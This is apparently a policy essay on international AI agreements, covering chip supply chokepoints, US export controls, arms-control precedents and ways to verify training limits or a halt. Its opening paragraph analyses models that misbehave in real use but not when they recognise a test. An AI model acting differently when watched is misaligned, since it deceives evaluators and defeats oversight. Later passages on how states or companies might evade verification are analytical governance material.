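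Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see it misbehave in 5% of them. If the next version recognises 90% of its tests, they will see it misbehave in 1%. The new version will look five times safer, though it behaves the same in real use. Testers can try to make tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition inside the model, but they can't simply correct the score, because they don't know how many tests the model recognised without showing it. A standard that rewarded low scores could encourage developers to build models that are better at recognising tests.

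The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as subjects for research. For now, an agreement would do better to standardise rules that don't require judging whether a model is safe. Governments could agree on which incidents companies must report and how soon, what access evaluators get, and how testers must describe the tools and number of attempts used to get each result. A body like Trager's could check from public documents whether a country had made these rules compulsory. Checking whether its companies complied would require people with access to the laboratories, just as assessors of money-laundering laws have to check how many people have been convicted.

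## Chokepoints in the supply of AI chips

A standards body can name a country that breaks the rules, but this hurts the country only if others then withhold something it needs. For money laundering, that was access to international banking. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for frontier AI, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them and very few companies can make them.

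A chokepoint like this can speed up an agreement because few parties have to consent. Suppose an agreement needs every supplier, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all of them accept is 73% with three suppliers and 21% with fifteen. Once the suppliers have agreed, they can refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement, and those countries can't buy from anyone else. The ozone treaty's trade rule was effective partly because there were few CFC producers.

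### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Neither India nor France, a major exporter of nuclear technology, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exporters could change their own rules without asking India, whereas a stricter treaty would have taken years and India could have stayed out of it.

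Later that year a committee of exporters published a "trigger list" of equipment that its members would sell only under IAEA inspection. In April 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began to meet privately in London. By January 1976 they had exchanged letters accepting common guidelines, nine months after their first meeting and twenty months after the Indian test. Eight more European countries joined over the next two years, and the group published its guidelines in 1978.

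The guidelines are not legally binding. Members agreed to export listed items only if the buyer's government promised not to use them in any nuclear explosive, accepted inspections, protected the items from theft and put the same conditions on any resale. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel, since those plants can produce material for bombs.

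French plans to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan fell through in 1976 and 1978, largely because of American pressure. After India's test the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did so, and that South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Export rules were only part of the reason, since he also credits alliances, the threat of sanctions and, perhaps above all, a growing norm against acquiring the bomb.

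The rules also had gaps. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies, often choosing components that no control list covered. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers did not meet between 1978 and 1991. They began to control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. India learned to build its own reactors, and in 2008 the group exempted it from the main export condition even though it had still not joined the treaty.

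The Nuclear Suppliers Group could form quickly because the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were both suppliers and neither had much to gain from a dozen new nuclear powers. The group's guidelines took nothing away from either country. By contrast, the United States uses its controls on AI chips to restrict its main rival, China.

### Who holds each stage of the chip supply

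In a purely technical sense, AI chips are a better chokepoint than nuclear equipment. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it (Xataka, *EEUU incorpora a Países Bajos a la alianza Pax Silica*, 2026). A single German firm, Zeiss, supplies the mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

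Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make the logic chips that do the calculations. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply constraints* puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, three companies make this memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States), and TSMC then packages it with the processor. Memory is now the most expensive component. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that it rose from 52% to 63% of component spending, while logic chips stayed at about 13–14%.

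American companies design most AI chips and own most of the computing power built from them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, mostly in chips Google designed.

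| Stage | Main companies | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between the three | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Most | United States |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | United States |

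TSMC makes the logic chips roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so if a government cut off fabrication, deliveries would fall about four months later. The cutoff would not affect chips already in data centres.

China also has a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking machines and many other products need. It has already restricted their export in response to American controls.

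### How Washington uses its position

The United States began its broad controls on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, later revised that rule. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and extended its authority to more goods made outside the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The United States can claim authority over products that never enter the country because American components and software are used at almost every stage of the supply chain.

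US export policy has loosened at times as well as tightened. In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared Nvidia's second-best chips for sale to China, but security conditions then held up the shipments (The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*). By April 2026 none had arrived, according to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Beijing had not allowed Chinese companies to buy them (RTVI, *Эксперты призвали США запретить экспорт ИИ-чипов в Китай*). If China has decided to do without these chips, the United States gains little leverage by withholding them.

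#### The November rule

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms, and that this was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

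The rule that the bureau released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries. The rule also applies if the data centre's direct customer is a firm elsewhere that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If the data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew. The rule can also cover chips that are already installed, if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

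The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. So 750 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks and nearly 10²⁵ in a year. That is far too little to train a frontier model today, but enough to matter if training becomes much more efficient. Companies can still apply for licences to exceed the limit, and the bureau will judge those applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

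#### The San Francisco Declaration

A day before the rule came out, the United States signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, minerals and energy that the State Department launched in December 2025. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "hostile actors" and to set up working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration sets no limits on AI models, and the first of its five proposed working groups is on "pro-innovation" policy.

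The two countries with the narrowest chokepoints, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not sign Pax Silica at its launch. Taiwan attended only as a guest, Asia Times reported. The Netherlands joined in June, but its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington that same week lobbying against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The bill, the MATCH Act, would cover the older machines that ASML still sells to China and the servicing of machines it has already delivered there. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and that countermeasures were possible if it passed. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reported this for Chinese state media,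 drawing on Reuters and Bloomberg.

The November rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and it denies Israeli chip designers the automatic approval available to designers in many allied countries, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Three of the nine partners therefore faced new American restrictions within a day of signing a promise to protect the supply chain together. There are good reasons for the restrictions, since chips are diverted through third countries, but a supplier group needs its members to believe they benefit from membership.

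#### The June suspension

The US government can also withhold the models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and had taken it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently out of concern about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Congressman Ted Lieu complained that the department had to make awkward use of an export law to do this, as reported in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai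 kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

The suspension of Fable took effect within days, while chip controls take months or years to have an effect. But it cut off Americans and allies as well as rivals. A government that relied on Fable to run its hospitals or tax office would have learned that an American official could end its access at short notice. That would give it a reason to sign whatever agreement the United States proposed, but also to find another supplier.

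### Whether one bloc's control helps

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls make a wider agreement more attractive. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. A country that wanted chips would have to accept oversight, and suppliers could track each chip by a unique number from the factory onwards. He expects the agreement to take years or decades, but notes that existing export controls already provide a base.

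China's reactions suggest that it doesn't see the present controls as an invitation. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI, according to Tseng in The Epoch Times. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that *China Daily* described Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". Chinese officials have some grounds for this reading, since American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead and Amodei himself warned against a Chinese lead. The controls have also encouraged Chinese developers to work on efficient models and software, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

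The American rules don't specify what China would have to do to get the chips, whereas buyers under the nuclear guidelines knew they could have a reactor if they accepted inspections. The controls could quickly become a bargaining asset if an American president decided to offer access to chips in exchange for restraint. Trump's willingness to sell Nvidia's second-best chips suggests that the controls are negotiable, though he wanted money and trade concessions in return.

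### What weakens the leverage

Within a year of the 2022 controls, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, was producing chips for a Huawei phone using a process the United States had hoped to keep out of its reach. A smuggling trade also developed, and several executives of American companies went to prison for it. The gap in hardware is still wide, however. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

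ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gap of that size should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

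In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude by sending it 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in September it attributed 151 million requests to Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90–99% less as a result. But a model that writes software still has to give the customer the code, which a distiller can run to test its quality. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts.

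Open-weight models give everyone else the same abilities. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Both figures compare released models, so they exclude any models the American laboratories are keeping back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it and needs only enough chips to run it.

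If Chinese laboratories get about half a year of progress from following American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to follow. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist sheltering from the wind behind the leader, and concludes that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, even if China signed nothing. This is a useful corrective to the common fear that China would overtake the United States, but it depends on rough estimates and on China remaining short of chips while American companies hold back.

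### How long a limit lasts

Efficiency gains are the most serious threat to any limit on computing power, because they help everybody, including people no government is watching. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes C operations to train today, and that better methods divide this number by g each year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. Suppose too that an unmonitored group can secretly assemble enough chips for u operations. The limit stops protecting anyone when C/gᵗ falls to u, and solving for t gives

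t = ln(C/u) / ln(g).

With C = 10²⁶ and u = 10²⁴, C/u is 100, and the limit lasts 4.2 years if g is 3 but only 2 years if g is 10. This assumes that the hidden supply of chips stays fixed. If the supply grows by a factor of h each year, the limit lasts ln(C/u) / (ln(g) + ln(h)) years.

| Hidden computing power | Limit lasts if g = 3 | Limit lasts if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, not growing | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
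| 10²⁴ operations, doubling every year | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²³ operations, not growing | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

The table shows that control over chips has little effect on g but can keep u small and stop it from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if two powers keep building data centres while obeying a pause, the one that is behind could secretly reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. Monitoring then has to become stricter and more expensive, and the agreement may cost more than the two powers are willing to pay even before the gap between their models has closed.

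Nobody knows g very well. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. A 2025 follow-up, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found somewhat higher rates. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Using 13 for g would be a mistake, because that figure appears to measure the price of running models, which also falls when chips and electricity get cheaper or companies cut their margins. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so an estimate from 2024 may well be too low. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so a higher limit leaves governments less time before somebody crosses it.

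A developer can also get round a training limit in a single step. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an ability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. In the example above, that reduction would use up the whole margin on the first day. Each use of the model would cost more, so a small group might have the ability but be unable to use it on a large scale.

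### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or do work. Training requires some operations that inference doesn't, so chip designers can leave them out or make them too slow to be useful. Designers could also make the chips run only models that have passed safety tests.

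The company Taalas has already built a chip with a single model fixed in the silicon, and *AI baked into silicon* says it uses a tenth of the power of a conventional chip. To switch to another model, Taalas has to change only two of about 100 metal layers, which takes about two months. Few customers want a chip that goes out of date with its model, but a pause on new models would remove that drawback.

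In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers write that a pause of this kind could last a decade or more. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Their estimate also depends on a nearly complete register of existing training chips, which would stay under supervision until their owners replaced them. Fithian thinks such a register is feasible because the chips are expensive and leave a long trail of sales and tax records. Cheating on the scale required would also be hard to hide. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

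The ten-year figure depends heavily on g. If g stayed at 3, the number of chips needed to repeat Astra's training in the same time would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and two chips would be enough by the end of the decade. If g fell to 1.5, the factor would be 58, and a cheat would still need more than 1,700 chips. The proposal says that the length of the pause depends on efficiency gains, and it mainly aims to prevent models well beyond Astra, which leaves more room for such gains. But even for a model that would take a hundred times Astra's computing power today, a g of 3 would reduce the requirement to about 170 chips in ten years. A ten-year pause therefore has to slow efficiency research as well as hardware. It probably would, since researchers need training chips to test their ideas, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that monitoring known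 chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centres.

The Berkeley authors raise some objections to their own proposal. Politicians in both countries may lack the patience, and the companies whose models the chips run could become protected monopolies. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against relying entirely on a regime that permits only inference. Checking that companies train within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue, which governments may find easier to accept than a complete ban. The Berkeley authors allow for some training in "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips openly under international supervision.

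Unlike the present export controls, the proposal would cut off the supply of training chips to American companies as well as Chinese ones. Beijing could therefore hardly call it containment, although the Americans would still be ahead when a pause began. The Netherlands and Taiwan could not impose the plan without Washington's agreement, because ASML depends on American parts and TSMC on American customers.

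## Narrow terms and ways to check them

A ten-year pause enforced through chips would require a great deal from the United States and China, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Governments can usually agree much sooner on a smaller deal that leaves out whatever either side cannot accept or check. A smaller deal does less, however, and may make a bigger one harder to get later.

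Whether governments should sign a narrow agreement first depends partly on how long it would delay a broad one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a broad agreement would prevent 8 units of harm a year but take ten years to negotiate, while a narrow one would prevent 2 units a year and take one year. Signing the narrow agreement first would prevent 18 units of harm in the nine years before the broad one is due. But a narrow success can also make voters and politicians lose interest, which delays the broad agreement. Each year of delay means 6 more units of harm, because only 2 units are prevented that year instead of 8. With a delay of d years, the narrow agreement's net benefit is 18 − 6d units, so it does more harm than good if the delay is longer than three years.

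The Montreal Protocol is a favourable case, since its members replaced a partial cut with a full phase-out in under three years. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is much harder to judge.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was almost twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, killing one crew member. The bomb was one of 231 that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

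In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed an end to nuclear testing, and for the next eight years the main obstacle was detecting violations. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes the opening positions. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest tests.

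In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva on a design for a system to monitor nuclear tests. About 170 posts on land, along with ships and aircraft, would pick up atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But a small underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the experts thought someone would sometimes have to visit the site to tell them apart.

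#### The argument over inspections

The two sides then spent years arguing about how many visits to allow. The United States first asked for 20 a year, which would have covered about a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. It later lowered its request to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three.

If 20 visits covered a fifth of the unexplained tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, the inspectors would have had a 68% chance of catching at least one test with 20 visits, 31% with seven, and 14% with three. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first and done better. Some American officials thought an imperfect system was enough, because even a moderate chance of exposure would deter cheating. Conservative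 senators wanted a system that nobody could beat, and critics of a ban came up with elaborate ways to evade it. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled the military arguing that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev gave another motive in his memoirs, writing that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position".

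The three powers stopped testing for almost three years from November 1958, with no treaty and no inspectors. The pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would.

#### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and he immediately withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing. He and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, said they would settle for a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to Harriman's telegram in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Each side could already detect tests in those places without entering the other's territory. Harriman and Hailsham also avoided tying the ban to the non-aggression pact that Khrushchev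 wanted. The text was ready on 25 July. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

Leaving out underground tests let negotiators finish the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days, but it doesn't explain why they agreed in 1963. The West had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which was developing its own bomb. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. A narrow agreement can evidently go unsigned for years until both rivals have a reason to sign it.

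#### What the treaty left open

To win over his generals, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Both countries tested more after the treaty than before it. From 1964 onwards, the United States carried out 683 tests and the Soviet Union 494, going by the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

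The treaty still did a lot of good. It ended atmospheric testing by the two countries that had done most of it. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. France and China never signed. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

But Kimball and Boese also think that removing the fallout weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. Nobody can say how much of that delay the 1963 treaty caused. The dispute over inspections might have blocked a complete ban for decades anyway.

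### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two superpowers then removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The remaining text went through quickly. The UN General Assembly commended it in December 1971, it opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

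At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision less exactly, to between 1969 and 1971, and says the aim was to use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production facilities, not counting a test site in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

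Other countries had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. American intelligence correctly suspected a leak from a military site, but this was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed (Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025)). The director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Moscow up to fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to let foreigners visit its military laboratories. Russian negotiators let the talks on those visits dwindle until they ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

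The absence of checks harmed honest members too. According to Leitenberg, the US Army and the FBI used a double agent after 1969 to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that the American programme was secretly continuing. He concludes that these reports did not influence the Soviet decision, but a Soviet official who believed them would have had no way under the convention to find out that they were false.

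Neither the Partial Test Ban Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention had inspectors, so their absence alone does not explain why the test ban worked and the convention failed. An atmospheric nuclear explosion spreads debris that other countries can collect, while a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine factory. Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme anyway, given how successfully Russia kept them out in the 1990s.

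### What an AI agreement could limit

An AI agreement could start with modest terms and move on to demanding ones. The more demanding terms generally need more intrusive checks, although human control of weapons is an exception.

#### Incident notification

If governments promised to report serious AI incidents, each could check the reports it received against what it knew from victims, its own security services and company disclosures. A party could cheat by staying silent, reporting late, or classing a serious incident as minor. Cheating would be risky when the victim was abroad, since Australia eventually learned of the Medicare breach. It would be much easier when the damage stayed at home or inside one company, as the Soviet government's story about bad meat suggests. Protection for employees who report violations would help, though less in a country that punishes them anyway.

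#### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, like the unwritten one from Shenzhen, is easy to make and nearly impossible to check. Governments could exchange their rules, describe their chains of command and invite each other to exercises, but none of this would show how a system behaves in war. A commander who approves every recommendation within two seconds technically satisfies the rule, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

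The difficulty of checking may not matter much for nuclear weapons, because each government would probably keep the promise without being watched. But on the battlefield the faster side often wins, so governments would be tempted to cheat and the promise is less reliable.

#### Testing before release

Everyone can see when a company releases a model. Foreign governments could check whether a test report came before the release and whether the law required one. They could also try out the model themselves.

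The simplest way to cheat is to test one model and release another. A tester can guard against this by recording a fingerprint, a short number calculated from all the model's parameters, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. That works only if the company lets someone calculate the second fingerprint on its servers. Otherwise the tester has to ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. But identical models can answer slightly differently on different chips, because the chips round numbers in a different order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as one of the technical problems verifiers have to solve.

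A company could also test half-heartedly, or simply never release its most dangerous model and use it internally.

#### Limits on training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of finding the chips from that of showing that the chips found are not being used for a large training run.

Big data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. Scher (2025) pointed out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much as an average home. A centre with 50,000 of them therefore draws as much power as a town. Scher also believes that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, which would make it practical to count new chips. He is less sure that small data centres could be found. Governments could order owners to register their chips,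 but the United States and China would each have to trust the other to enforce the order. One remedy is a challenge inspection, in which a country that suspects a hidden site can demand a visit.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have several ways to check what the chips are doing:

- **Rerunning part of the work.** The owner keeps a log of every calculation, and inspectors repeat a random sample on other machines. If 1% of the entries are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the log is.
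- **Slowing the links between chips.** In training, groups of chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, whereas they can answer users' questions with very little traffic between groups.
- **Having the chips report on themselves.** This would give the most detail, but today's chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and can take them apart.

Slow links could be very effective. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Over a link carrying a billion bits a second, one exchange would take almost four and a half hours, and a run with 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years. A developer that learned to train with 1/500 of the traffic could finish the exchanges in about five weeks. Researchers are already working on such methods for commercial reasons, so inspectors would have to keep reviewing the limit.

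A party could also split a large run into several that each stay under the limit, or disguise training as work for customers. An undeclared data centre is the most dangerous form of cheating, because none of these methods works on chips that inspectors haven't found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining methods so that each covers the others' weak points. A cheat would then have to deceive power companies, chip suppliers and its own employees at once.

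#### A halt

Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to watch people as well as chips, because better methods can make up for smaller training runs. They could interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and look for unexplained improvements in permitted models. A party could cheat with a small team, modest hardware and a good idea, which would be even harder to detect than a biological weapons laboratory.

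### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They would be the first members of its executive council, and each could gather its own evidence about the other.

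The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

MIRI's treaty text would also ban further training of a finished model if that training used more than 10²³ operations. A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code before starting. If the treaty's inspectorate did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the inspectorate could extend the deadline and later order a pause. The council could make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars, if two-thirds of its members agreed.

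These limits are very low. Even DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the amount at which the ban starts. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like R1 in the same way.

Owners would also have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a well-run training job, a hidden cluster of that size could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

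That margin would not last without controls on research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, in three years 16 chips could do what takes more than 400 today. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They hope the restrictions can be enforced because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, can do this research. In his talk, however, Scher listed checking the research ban among the plan's weak points.

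The draft lists other drawbacks. The agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and hurt financial markets, and it could last for decades. The chips would still exist, so a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to resume training quickly. Leaders who feared that a rival had a secret project might start one of their own.

Whether all this is worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. Neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as if it believed the risk were that high, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They therefore suggest building up to a halt in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. The first stages look much like the incident talks that the two governments have already begun, but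 a government can accept those stages without agreeing to a halt.

### Inspectors instead of new hardware

Choussat and Khoja argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for chips that can prove what they are doing without revealing secrets, though many people who favour one think it does. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could look at everything but not change it, and could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of how the company uses its chips.

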